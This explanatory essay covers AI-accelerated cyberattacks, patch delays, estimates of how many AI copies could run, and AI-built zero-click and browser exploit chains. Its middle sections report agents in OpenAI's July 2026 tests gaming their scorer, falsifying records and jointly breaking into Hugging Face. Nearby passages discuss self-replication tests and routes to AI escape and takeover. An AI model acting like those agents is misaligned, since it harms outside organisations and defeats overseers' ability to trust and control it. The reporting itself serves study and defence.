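Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* gives a median of 43 days for organisations to fully fix flaws that attackers were already exploiting, up from 32 a year earlier. Defenders had the strongest reason to fix these flaws quickly. Because the figure measures full fixes, an organisation that updates 99 servers in a day and the hundredth six weeks later counts as slow, and until then it is still open to attack through the hundredth.

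Installing an update may take minutes, but the organisation first has to find every machine that needs it, including any missing from its records. It then has to test whether the update breaks other programs and pick a time when the machines can restart. A bank may allow restarts only a few times a month. Skipping the tests saves time, but a faulty update could stop the payments system, as an attack might.

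Some equipment is difficult to update. A hospital scanner may run an old operating system that its maker no longer supports, and a factory controller may have to run for months without a break. Handling flaws in such devices can take a long time. In DIVD CSIRT's case list, a case about six vulnerabilities in Enphase gateways, which connect solar panels to the internet, lasted 841 days, and one about Mennekes charging stations for electric cars lasted 673. Those periods include reporting, negotiation and publication, so they do not measure how long owners took to install a fix.

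Organisations also have to choose what to fix first. Attackers exploited fewer than 1% of software vulnerabilities in 2025, according to figures from the company VulnCheck that TechTarget reports, so treating every flaw as an emergency would waste most of the effort. VulnCheck also counted more than 14,400 exploits for about 10,500 vulnerabilities, a rise of 16.5% in a year. AI-generated code accounted for part of the increase, and much of it did not work, but defenders still have to spend time finding out which exploits do.

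Software maintainers, who write the fixes, have the same problem with bug reports. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on a vast number of devices. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he estimated that about a fifth of the security reports his team received that year were worthless AI output, and that only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. Even at the low end, the team spent about 30 hours reviewing reports for each real flaw it found, before starting on a fix.

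More accurate AI systems do not necessarily reduce the work for volunteers. Stenberg said in 2026 that the worthless reports had mostly given way to good ones, which took up hours of his day. A false report can simply be rejected, but a real one needs a fix, tests and a new release, which every user then has to install. If AI finds flaws faster than volunteers can fix them, the number of known but unfixed flaws grows, even when everyone involved is trying to help.

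Repair can be quick where one organisation controls the source. When someone published malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a free tool for training AI models, the security company Socket detected them in 18 minutes. They were available for 42 minutes, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Anyone who had downloaded one still had to clean up their own machines.

### Did AI make the attacks faster?

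Breakout times were falling before criminals had capable agents, although security companies often attribute the shorter times to AI. Measured in minutes, most of the drop in CrowdStrike's annual averages had happened by 2024.

| Year | Average breakout time | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes | |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | −14% |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | −26% |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | −23% |
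| 2025 | 29 minutes | −40% |

Between 2021 and 2024 the average fell by about 21% a year. At that rate it would have reached 38 minutes in 2025, but the actual average was nine minutes lower. That gap is roughly the part of the fall that might need a new explanation, and agents are one possible explanation. ReliaQuest's average of 34 minutes was 29% lower than the year before, which is closer to the old trend. The same doubt applies to Mandiant's figures for the time from disclosure to exploitation, since most of the fall in that time had also happened by 2023.

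Attackers had other ways to speed up. Those who buy stolen passwords can log in instead of breaking in, and ordinary scripts can repeat the steps that worked on the last victim. Better detection may also have pushed them to hurry. ReliaQuest says that 80% of ransomware groups used automation, AI or both, so the figure would include a group that used scripts but no AI.

AI can also save attackers time before they enter a network, which breakout figures don't measure. Sophos (2026), another security company, describes a criminal whose agents developed and tested nearly 80 software modules, with more than 70 techniques for avoiding detection. The agents reduced weeks of this preparation to days, and he then used the results to deploy ransomware. Sophos concludes that AI has changed the speed of attacks more than their basic methods.

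The evidence that AI was a cause is stronger for late 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Eurasia Review. *AI agenten bij Vlaamse gemeenten en het DIVD* (Lahousse, 2026) reports that DIVD identified the tool used against it as ARTEX, an open-source program in which a language model carries out security tests. The FBI's November alert was about the same tool. Researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, although Eurasia Review cautions that such counts do not show how many people used them for crime. Amazon also described an AI-assisted campaign against East Asian universities in which some long attempts failed.

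Lahousse argues that the attackers have become faster and cheaper rather than cleverer, and that they still get in mainly through passwords, administration systems and flaws defenders already knew about. YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) reports that in a laboratory test by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, ARTEX took over an outdated server running GitLab, a program for managing code, in 35 minutes for €2. A skilled person might have taken over such an old server just as quickly, but would almost certainly have cost more.

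## Running many copies at once

In the Dutch laboratory test, one agent took over an outdated server in 35 minutes for €2. A thousand agents could try a thousand such servers in the same 35 minutes for about €2,000. A human gang could not grow that fast, because it has to find, vet and train each new member.

### What copying provides

On a server that already holds a model's weights, each new copy needs only some memory for its own text and can start in about a second. An empty server has to load the weights first, which takes 20 seconds if they fill 100 gigabytes and the server reads five gigabytes a second.

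Every copy starts with the same skill, whereas a thousand hired programmers vary in ability. An operator can also save an agent partway through its work and start many copies from that point. For example, if an agent spends three hours reading a company's documents, the operator can then start 50 copies, each with a different task, and avoid 147 hours of repeated reading. If one copy fails at its task, the operator can try again from the saved state.

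Copies do not automatically know what the others have found. They can send each other notes, but each copy has to read them, and a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. A developer can instead train the model's weights on what the copies have done, so that every copy has what was learned without reading notes. This requires control of the weights and a lot of hardware, so a criminal who rents access to someone else's model has to rely on notes.

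An AI adversary can run more copies of itself on hardware it already uses, or it can spread to new hardware. It can add copies on its existing hardware as long as there is spare capacity, but whoever controls that hardware can switch them all off together. Spreading to new hardware is much harder, but it matters more to the case for catastrophic risk because defenders would have to find the copies before they could stop them.

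### How many copies the hardware could run

A developer can estimate how many copies it could run from the computation that trained the model. If training took *C* operations and one copy uses *r* operations a second, the same amount of computation could run

*N* = *C* / (*r* × *T*)

copies for *T* seconds each. A year has about 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds.

Karnofsky got his figure of several hundred million copies by dividing the computation needed to train a model by the computation needed to run it. In a footnote to his Cold Takes essay, he assumed that training a human-level model would take 10<sup>30</sup> operations and that running it would take 10<sup>14</sup> a second. That gives 10<sup>16</sup> seconds of running time, or about 317 million years. The developer could therefore run about 317 million copies for a year, which Karnofsky compared with 5 to 10% of the world's working-age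 population.

He adapted both inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which used the human brain as a guide to how much computation such a model might need. He assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computation in her central estimate. Using her central estimate with the same training run reduces the result to 32 million copies. At 2021 prices of about $1 for 10<sup>17</sup> operations, the training run would have cost $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world's annual output.

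Steinhardt made a similar calculation for language models, starting from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The computation that trained GPT-3 could have produced about 900 billion tokens. At 500 tokens a minute, his figure for the speed of human thought, that comes to about 3,400 years of work. He expected a 2030 model to use about 33,000 times as much computation in training.

The amount of work grows more slowly than training computation, because developers use some of the extra computation to train larger models, which take more computation to run. Under the scaling law Steinhardt used, the computation needed to run a model grows with the square root of training computation, so a 33,000-fold increase in training computation allows only about 180 times as much work. He then adjusted for GPT-3 having been about four times larger than ideal and for a likely shortage of training text.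 His final estimate was 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million.

| Model | Operations to train it | Operations a second for one copy at human speed | Work the same computation could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (Steinhardt) | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 3,400 years |
| Language model of 2030 (Steinhardt) | 10<sup>28</sup> | About 2 × 10<sup>14</sup>, implied by his result | 1.8 million years |
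| Human-level model of about 2036 (Karnofsky) | 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> | 317 million years |

Karnofsky's result is about 180 times Steinhardt's, mainly because he assumed a training run 100 times larger. Steinhardt thought a run that size would produce a larger model, so it would yield only about ten times as much work, or 18 million years.

The number of copies that can run at once also depends on how long the training took. If it took 1.2 years, the longest Steinhardt considered, the same chips could run 1.5 million copies at human speed. He also pointed out that copies working at five times human speed could do the 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months, matching the pace of about 39 million people working 2,000 hours a year. However, the developer would need enough chips to repeat the entire training run in 2.4 months, six times as many as it would have after a 1.2-year run.

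Steinhardt estimated that if a million copies each learn for a day, they gather a million days of experience, which he rounded to 2,500 years. The developer could combine what they learned into one update of the weights and apply it to every copy. But much of that experience would be repetition, since a million copies that run into the same error on the same day learn little more than one would.

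Developers have run far fewer agents than this. Anthropic's internal platform runs roughly 30,000 at a time, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands for a set of tests in July 2026. Their hardware could probably support many more. At the rates DeepSeek reported, an eight-chip server could generate text for about 700 users at once, so a developer with 100,000 similar chips could serve nearly nine million. If half the chips were processing input instead, it could serve about half as many. The best models of 2026 may need more hardware per copy, especially for agents that keep a long history in memory. Still, a developer could plausibly run millions of copies on its own chips, though a thief would have access to far fewer chips.

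### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

The best-documented case of many agents attacking together came from tests that OpenAI ran in July 2026. The tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can attack software. Each agent had to use a specified flaw to break into a target program and bring back a piece of data, the *flag*, as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of them were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

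Agents had improvised ways to communicate before. In May, during training, one left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking for a file it could not reach. Others found such notes and added their own. By early July, agents were using the store so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI took it offline, replaced it and restarted the tests on 7 July. Most of the agents involved in what followed ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

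OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board the agents had made. (Cotra also wrote the report behind Karnofsky's estimate.)

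On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were trying to pass their tests. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into the target. They didn't submit it because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They spent most of the next four days looking for ways to fool this check. OpenAI's version didn't have one, so any of them could have passed immediately by submitting the flag.

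One agent soon became the main organiser. It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger computing budget, so the founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over. It divided the problem into three lines of work: replacing the target programs with easier ones, falsifying the record of what agents had done, and interfering with the scoring. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this organiser.

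The agents also developed rules for working together, some of which resemble those of a human organisation.

| Difficulty | What the agents did | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Too many messages in one place | Set up personal mailboxes | The first stayed empty, but agents copied a later one |
| Several agents changing the same files | Named an owner and posted "hold" or "veto" notices | Agents often obeyed, but one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections |
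| An owner that stopped replying | Another agent announced a countdown and took over | The owner returned and accepted the takeover |
| Messages under the wrong name | Signed messages cryptographically | Agents sent 429 signed messages, but at least one seems to have trusted a signature without checking it |

The attack on Hugging Face began as a search for clues about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face passwords or keys exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to obtain files from Hugging Face's servers. A second agent confirmed the finding, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to join in. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands on the servers and became one of several coordinators, which assigned the rest to separate "lanes" of the attack.

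OpenAI found that in under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator powers in several server clusters. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

Many of the agents stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, probably because of something outside their control. On 13 July, Hugging Face, which was investigating the intrusion, shut out the rest. A week later, OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents.

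### What the numbers added

A few agents made the main discoveries. One found both the exposed credentials and the first way in, and posted them to the board, where hundreds of others could use them within hours. Having more agents made it more likely that at least one would find something. Among the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some time before the attack, the share taking part in it rose from about 20% to over 90% in a day.

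Some agents also took risks that few people would accept. Several experiments were likely to crash an agent or make it fail its own task, and only the other agents could use the results. The organiser appointed recruiters to find agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuade them to volunteer. When one agent hesitated, another reminded it of its promise and argued that the result would save hundreds of others. One experiment revealed part of the command that started the scoring. An agent working alone could not have seen this, because its run ended when it submitted its answer. Another volunteer never reported back, and a notice on the board warned the others not to try the same thing.

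Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group of agents reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. They were less sure how much of the coordination helped. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, sometimes overwrote each other's work, and spent a lot of effort on theories that proved wrong. The study had no control group of the same agents without a message board, so it is hard to separate the benefit of working together from the benefit of having so many agents.

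The investigators also depended on AI agents to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. OpenAI eventually let the investigators process up to 400 million tokens a minute, about as much text as 1.3 million people could read in that time. The investigators warned that their agents made errors and may have overstated how impressive and well organised the attackers were.

The July agents partly fit Bostrom's idea of a copy clan that does not quarrel. Each had its own task to pass, yet most shared discoveries freely, and the investigators did not notice any free riding. But one agent accused an unknown agent of recklessly or maliciously changing its work, and another decided the attack was wrong and did not take part. OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate, so models with different training might behave differently.

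### Spreading to new hardware

The July agents could run commands on other organisations' computers, but the models still ran on OpenAI's chips. To keep running without OpenAI, an agent would need a copy of its weights and suitable hardware to run them on. It would also need accounts with the hardware supplier, and either money to pay for the hardware or a way to use it without the owner noticing. A criminal can skip the hardest step, obtaining the weights, by downloading a model whose weights are openly available.

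Karnofsky argued in Cold Takes that keeping the number of AI systems small would not remove the danger. He wrote that if there were few copies but a lot of ordinary computing power, one system could start with a few copies on hacked servers and grow from there.

Hijacked home computers would be much less useful than Sotala's botnet estimate suggests. Suppose a leading model's weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and a home machine has 16 gigabytes of fast memory. One copy would need 63 machines, and each would have to pass its results to the next over the internet for every token. With a delay of 20 milliseconds at each step, the copy would take about 1.2 seconds per token. At that rate, 30,000 tokens of reasoning would take ten hours, compared with ten minutes for a model writing 50 tokens a second. Smaller models fit on one machine but are less capable, so a serious adversary would look for data-centre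 chips.

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, 86 tests of the skills a model would need to spread by itself. The tests cover getting money and other resources, copying out weights, starting up on new hardware and staying there. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models tested. Given ten attempts, it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest form. Models could rent cloud servers and copy weights past simple security, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of spreading on their own.

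The institute later reported that the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. As with the institute's 32-step attack, a model is less likely to succeed when it has to complete every step in a row. If four independent stages each succeed 60% of the time, all four succeed in only about 13% of attempts. An adversary could try again, but each failure might alert the company whose weights or servers it was targeting.

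Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had made a stronger claim in 2024, reporting that two openly available models created working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The machine used already held the models' weights and had room for another copy, so the trials left out most of the obstacles in the institute's tests.

None of these tests included 2026 models, which are much better at breaking into computers. That skill helps mainly with stealing weights and gaining access to servers. It helps less with hiding a heavy load on expensive chips, because the chips' owners monitor their use and expect to be paid. Even on OpenAI's own network, the agents' activity in early July drew attention when it brought down the software store.

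### Dividing and managing the work

An attacker with a hundred agents and a hundred potential victims can assign each agent one victim, and the agents hardly need to communicate. A complicated attack on a single victim is harder to divide among them, because what one agent should do next often depends on what another has just found.

In 2025 Anthropic advised against using several agents for work in which the agents depend heavily on one another or all need the same information. For this reason, it considered most programming less suitable than research. It also said agents were not yet very good at delegating to one another in real time. The July incident suggests that they have improved since then.

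Running more agents also takes more computation. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that Anthropic's research product uses 3.75 times as many tokens with several agents as with one. The extra computation can be worthwhile, since the agents can try different strategies and each has to keep track of only part of the problem. But for an adversary with a fixed number of chips, such a team is worth running only if it achieves nearly four times as much as a single agent.

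Communication becomes harder as a group grows. Among 1,200 agents there are 719,400 possible pairs, too many for each agent to deal directly with every other. A shared message board avoids the need for direct contact, but each agent then has to search the same messages. On the second day, the list of message titles on the July board reached 14 megabytes, or several million tokens, and the agents started using mailboxes to avoid reading it.

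Checking the copies' results also takes work. When Anthropic set 45 agents to look for flaws in 15 open-source software projects, it gave them identical instructions and a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent then decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. Without that last step, 45 similar agents might report the same flaw many times.

One critic of Karnofsky's essay doubted that anyone could put hundreds of millions of new workers to use within a year. A manager who suddenly got a million staff would have to define their jobs and build a hierarchy to supervise them, and skilled office workers have to do things in the right order without getting in each other's way. The critic also argued that many ideas become valuable only after physical development, trials and regulatory approval, which extra copies can do little to speed up.

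The same critic suggested some replies. Research may divide into separate pieces more easily than other work, organisations would have years to adapt as AI improved, and more capable AI systems could supervise the rest. The July agents give some support to the last reply, since they produced their own coordinators and rules within days. But there were only about 1,200 of them, and Karnofsky's estimate is roughly 260,000 times that number.

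The objection applies more strongly to an AI economy than to an AI adversary. A company needs most of its workers to do something useful, while an intruder may need to succeed only once in thousands of attempts. The critic thought an AI takeover was plausible even without such enormous numbers.

### Shared blind spots

Because copies have the same weights, they tend to make the same mistakes. Security researchers use the term *correlated failure* for cases where many systems fail together because they share a weakness. Suppose that 30% of targets have a defence that the model never recognises, and that each copy independently has a 10% chance of getting into any of the other 70%. A single copy then has a 7% chance of getting into a randomly chosen target. The chance rises to 46% with ten copies and about 70% with 50, and it stays at about 70% with a thousand.

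An adversary could raise that ceiling by adding a different model. If the second model also failed on 30% of targets, and its failures were unrelated to the first model's, only 9% of targets would be safe from both. The failures would probably overlap more, since developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods. An adversary can also vary the instructions or give copies different information, which helps more when a mistake comes from how the task was described than when it comes from the model's weights.

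The July agents' belief about the scorer was an error of this kind. Agents drew the same conclusion from the same paper and repeated it to newcomers, so adding agents put more effort into the wrong problem. They warned newcomers not to look at flags already worked out, in case the nonexistent check disqualified them. An agent that submitted its flag and reported the result could have corrected the rest, but agents normally stopped running once they had submitted.

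Copies can also fail together because they depend on the same hardware or the same operator. All eleven agents that investigators identified as the attack's leading coordinators had stopped by early 12 July, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all use of the research model, which ended every remaining copy under its control.

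## Breaking in without any action by the victim: zero-click exploits

Intruders often need somebody to make a mistake, such as opening a fake invoice or typing a password into a fake login page. A *zero-click exploit* works without the victim opening, clicking or approving anything. The attacker sends data to a device, and a flaw in the device's software lets the attacker in. Spyware companies have sold such exploits to governments for years, at prices that kept them rare. In 2026 several teams used AI models to build zero-click exploits, or something close to them, and some took only days.

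### Code that runs before anyone looks

A phone starts processing a message before its owner sees it. To show a preview of a photograph, it has to recognise the file format, decompress the picture and draw a small version. It also has to process the data from an incoming call before it can ring. According to WhatsApp's lawsuit against the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group, attackers used a flaw in the app's calling feature in 2019 to send spyware to about 1,400 devices, whether or not the owners answered.

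Anyone who can send data to a phone may be able to reach a flaw in the code that reads that data. In *Fuzzing ImageIO*, Groß (2020) of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, reported several flaws in the code that Apple's devices use to read images. Popular messaging apps ran this code without any action by the user. In separate work on iMessage, Apple's messaging service, Groß (2020) showed that an attacker who knew only a person's phone number or email address could take control of their iPhone within a few minutes. Apple had fixed that flaw in August 2019.

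Servers automatically accept data from strangers, so attackers can often exploit a flaw in a server program without any action by a victim also. Security researchers mostly use the term "zero-click" for attacks on phones and personal computers, where a person would normally have a chance to ignore or refuse what arrives.

### FORCEDENTRY, stage by stage

The best-documented zero-click exploit is FORCEDENTRY, which NSO used to install its Pegasus spyware on Apple devices. Citizen Lab (2021), a research group at the University of Toronto, found it while examining a Saudi activist's phone. NSO had probably been using it since at least February 2021, and Apple released a fix on 13 September.

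A single flaw rarely gives an attacker everything they need. RET2 Systems (2018) explain that running code on the device may be only the first step, because modern systems confine risky programs to a *sandbox*, a set of restrictions on what a hijacked program can reach. The attacker then needs a way out of the sandbox and a way to stay on the device. Each stage usually requires its own exploit, and attackers call the series a *chain*.

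In the FORCEDENTRY exploit, the attackers sent a PDF over iMessage, named as if it were a GIF, a common type of animated image. According to Willison (2021), in *A deep dive into an NSO zero-click iMessage exploit*, iMessage passed incoming images to several pieces of software to find out which could read them. One of them could read PDFs and still supported JBIG2, an old compression format that hardly anyone uses to send images by phone.

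That code contained a memory error. A program reserves a stretch of memory for data, and if it reserves too little, the data can run past the end and overwrite whatever is stored next to it. In FORCEDENTRY, a number grew too large for the space that held it, so the program reserved too little memory for the image.

Overwriting memory gives an attacker control only if they know what to write and where. A malicious web page can contain a script that inspects memory and adapts the attack, but an image cannot normally run a script. NSO's developers got around this by using the image format's ability to combine black and white pixels through simple logical operations. They strung together more than 70,000 of these operations to build a small working computer inside the image decoder. Project Zero's Ian Beer and Groß called FORCEDENTRY "one of the most technically sophisticated exploits we've ever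 seen", SecurityWeek reported.

The decoder ran inside a sandbox. Beer and Groß (2022) found that the exploit escaped it without using any further memory errors. It sent a request to a more privileged program that manages the phone's mobile connection. That program accepted a much wider range of data than it needed, including data that could contain commands, and it carried out the commands through a series of ordinary features that each worked roughly as programmed. Defences against memory errors therefore had no effect at this stage.

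The exploit also deleted the file that had delivered it. It then sent the phone's model and software version to a server and fetched the next stage of the attack, but Beer and Groß could not trace it beyond that point. Attackers would normally then make sure the spyware survives a restart. An attacker with a working zero-click exploit may not need to, because they can send the exploit again.

Apple tightened the features that FORCEDENTRY had abused, but NSO found another way in. In September 2023 Citizen Lab discovered BLASTPASS, a new zero-click exploit chain that worked against the latest version of the iPhone's software. The target worked for a civil society organisation based in Washington (Beer, 2025, *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*). Like FORCEDENTRY, BLASTPASS began with a flaw in image-reading code.

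### What the attacker gains from removing the mistake

Training staff to recognise and report suspicious messages helps against phishing, because the attacker needs somebody to respond to a message that can make them suspicious. It does not help against an exploit that shows the victim no message. The Loop's *Amazing deep dive into the Apple iMessage NSO zero-click exploit* (2021) quotes Project Zero's view that "short of not using a device", nobody can prevent such an attack.

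A zero-click exploit helps an attacker much more against one particular person than against a large organisation. Suppose each employee has a 2% chance of falling for a phishing message. An attacker who writes to 100 employees has an 87% chance of fooling at least one, and still has a 63% chance if training halves each employee's risk. Phishing is therefore often good enough against a large organisation. But an attacker who needs to fool one particular person, such as a cautious administrator, would have only the 2% chance.

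A zero-click exploit also lets the attacker choose when to break in. A phishing message may sit unopened over a weekend, whereas a phone usually processes an incoming image within seconds. Waiting for someone to open a message is one of the delays that an AI adversary cannot shorten by using faster models, and a zero-click exploit removes it from the initial break-in.

### What buyers pay

Prices give a rough measure of how scarce these exploits are. Software makers pay *bounties* to researchers who report flaws. Brokers, who resell exploits mostly to governments, usually pay more because their customers want the flaws to stay unfixed.

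At the hacking contest Pwn2Own, Daan Keuper and Thijs Alkemade of Computest won $200,000 for an attack on the video-calling program Zoom that needed no action from the victim, according to Packet Storm's *Critical Zoom vulnerability triggers remote code execution without user input*. Xakep's *ИБ-специалист получил 250 000 долларов за уязвимость обхода песочницы в Chrome* (2025) reports that a researcher received $250,000 for a single escape from the sandbox of Google's Chrome browser. Google's largest bounty at the time of that article was $605,000, which it paid in 2022 for a chain of five Android flaws.

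| Buyer | What the exploit does | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdfense, a broker (2024 price list) | Takes over an iPhone | $5–7 million offered |
| Apple (bounties announced in 2025) | Takes over a device with no click | Up to $2 million, before bonuses |
| Apple (same list) | Takes over a device after one click | Up to $1 million |
| Google (2022) | Breaks into Android through five flaws | $605,000 paid |
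| Google (2025) | Escapes Chrome's sandbox | $250,000 paid |
| Pwn2Own (2021) | Takes over a computer through Zoom | $200,000 paid |

Apple pays twice as much for an exploit chain that works without a click as for one that needs a single click. But prices reflect what buyers expect to gain as well as how hard the work is, so a high price doesn't prove that an exploit was expensive to make.

Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which one of the security company's researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a way to run commands on websites that use WordPress, a very common publishing program. The work cost $25, and the broker price of $500,000 was 20,000 times that. If many people can make such an exploit for $25, its price will probably not stay that high for long. The $25 doesn't include the researcher's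 time or his knowledge of which programs are worth examining. Searchlight Cyber held back the details over a weekend so that site owners could update, but two other companies had reproduced the whole attack by the end of that weekend.

### Zoom in under a day

On 11 August 2026, A Security, a start-up that looks for ways to attack software, announced that it had built a zero-click exploit for Zoom with publicly available AI models. The exploit used flaws, which the company named "Zoomsday", in the feature that lets people draw and type on a shared screen. Zoom's program didn't check the sender's figure for how much data was coming, so it could write past the end of the memory it had set aside. *AI Helps Researchers Uncover Zoom Zero-Click RCE in Less Than a Day* (Underhill, 2026) reports that A Security confirmed the attack on Windows, macOS, iPhones and Android phones.

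This attack was zero-click, but the attacker and the victim had to be in the same meeting while someone was sharing a screen. The presenter could attack everyone watching. An ordinary participant could directly attack only the presenter, but could then use the presenter's computer to attack the rest of the meeting.

According to CyberInsider, Idan Levcovich, a senior researcher at A Security, found the flaws on 8 June, had a working exploit the next day and told Zoom on 10 June. A Security says it needed fewer than 20 prompts. In The Indian Express' *‘Zoomsday’ security flaw exposes new risk of screen sharing*, the company's co-founder Omer Gull estimates that the work would previously have taken five people about six months.

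The number of prompts is a poor measure of how much the people contributed. In SC Media's *Zoom vulnerabilities could enable RCE against meeting participants*, Levcovich said the team used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 with tools for taking programs apart. The researchers watched Zoom's program during live calls, picked out the drawing feature as a promising target and asked the model to look for memory errors there. They had earlier tried having an AI agent rank the possible targets, with little success, according to Tom's Hardware's *Critical 'Zoomsday' flaw enables total device takeover during Zoom calls*. By using their expertise to choose where to look, the researchers may have saved the model weeks of searching.

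Even experts can spend a long time looking in the wrong place. When Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero searched Zoom for zero-click flaws before such models existed, she fed large amounts of automatically generated input to the part that reads chat messages. She found nothing there and had to look elsewhere in the program (Silvanovich, 2022).

The firm A Security calls the Zoom exploit a "weapon" for which governments would normally pay millions, according to Privacy Guides' *Severe Zoom Vulnerabilities Allow Malicious Meeting Participants to Take Over Your Device* (2026). The firm had emerged from secrecy only in June, with $37 million in funding, and had good reason to want attention. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in Zoom Products* rates the two worst flaws 8.3 out of 10 for severity. Zoom had released fixes in June and July, and nobody had reported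 a real attack when the news came out, according to The Hacker News' *Zoom Annotation Flaws Could Let a Meeting Participant Hijack Another Attendee's Client* (2026).

### A Chrome chain in six days

XBOW, the company that topped the US leaderboard for reporting flaws, published more difficult work on 13 October. It had linked three previously unknown flaws in Chrome so that a web page could run code on a Windows computer outside the browser's protections. Google paid $250,000 for the work. This was the first award of that size for a complete chain of flaws under rules from April 2026, according to IlSoftware.it's *Chrome violato in 6 giorni con l'AI* (2026).

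The victim had to load the page, so this was not a zero-click exploit. The difference is small in practice, because people load pages all day and an attacker may be able to tamper with one the victim already visits.

One researcher, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, built the chain between 2 and 7 August with agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that the AI use cost about $40,000. The agents searched Chrome's source code, tested ideas and wrote first drafts of the exploit. People chose the targets, challenged the results and decided which pieces to join. Google turned out to already know about one flaw in the chain, and XBOW replaced it with a spare.

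Dolan-Gavitt estimates that four people would once have needed six to nine months for such a chain, or 24 to 36 person-months. But the six days followed months of preparation. XBOW set itself the challenge in January, and its first complete chain took two months. According to Playtech's *Un AI a ajutat cercetătorii să „spargă” Chrome în șase zile*, Dolan-Gavitt also stresses that the team applied considerable human expertise and judgement, and he rejects the conclusion that a model could repeat the attack without specialists.

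Another company's experience suggests that six days is unusually fast. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* (2026) describes a chain of five Chrome flaws that took three months of part-time work with AI models from three developers. AI did a large share of the work, and the flaws earned $117,000 in bounties.

### Five chains from one unreleased model

Later in October, Anthropic reported that an unreleased research model had found flaws in five widely used systems and turned them into working exploits in the laboratory. It said the model did this after "initial prompting" and with "little human involvement". If so, the model did most of what people had done at XBOW. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) points out that outsiders can confirm the fixes but not how much the model did alone, because Anthropic did not describe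 what people contributed at each step.

Only the Linux exploit gave an attacker full control of a machine over the network without a login or any action by a user. It worked only on servers that use an optional networking feature. The Windows exploit also required no user action, but it could only crash a server. The other three required either a visit to a web page or physical access to the phone.

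| Exploit | What had to happen first | What the attacker got |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom (A Security) | Attacker and victim joined the same screen-sharing meeting | Control of the victim's Zoom program and access to their data |
| Chrome on Windows (XBOW) | Victim loaded a web page | Ability to run programs on the computer |
| Chrome on a Mac (Anthropic) | Victim loaded a web page | Ability to run programs on the computer |
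| Safari (Anthropic) | Victim visited a malicious page | Data from other sites where the victim had signed in |
| Android (Anthropic) | Attacker got hold of the locked phone | Photos and other data |
| Windows server (Anthropic) | Server accepted a recent type of web connection | A crash, which the attacker could repeat |
| Linux server (Anthropic) | Server ran the optional networking feature | Full control |

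Anthropic told the software makers about every flaw before publishing. Chrome had the most, and Anthropic had reported 62 flaws there that Google rated high or critical and fixed, including 13 ways out of the sandbox. Google's release notes credit an Anthropic researcher "assisted by Claude" for some of them.

### How much help the models still need

Earlier in the year, models needed more help even with flaws that somebody else had found. In April, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called strikingly capable at computer security. A researcher at the company Hacktron then tried an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* reports that the model built an exploit for an outdated copy of Chrome inside the chat program Discord. This took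 a week, $2,283 of AI use and about 20 hours of the researcher's time to get the model out of dead ends.

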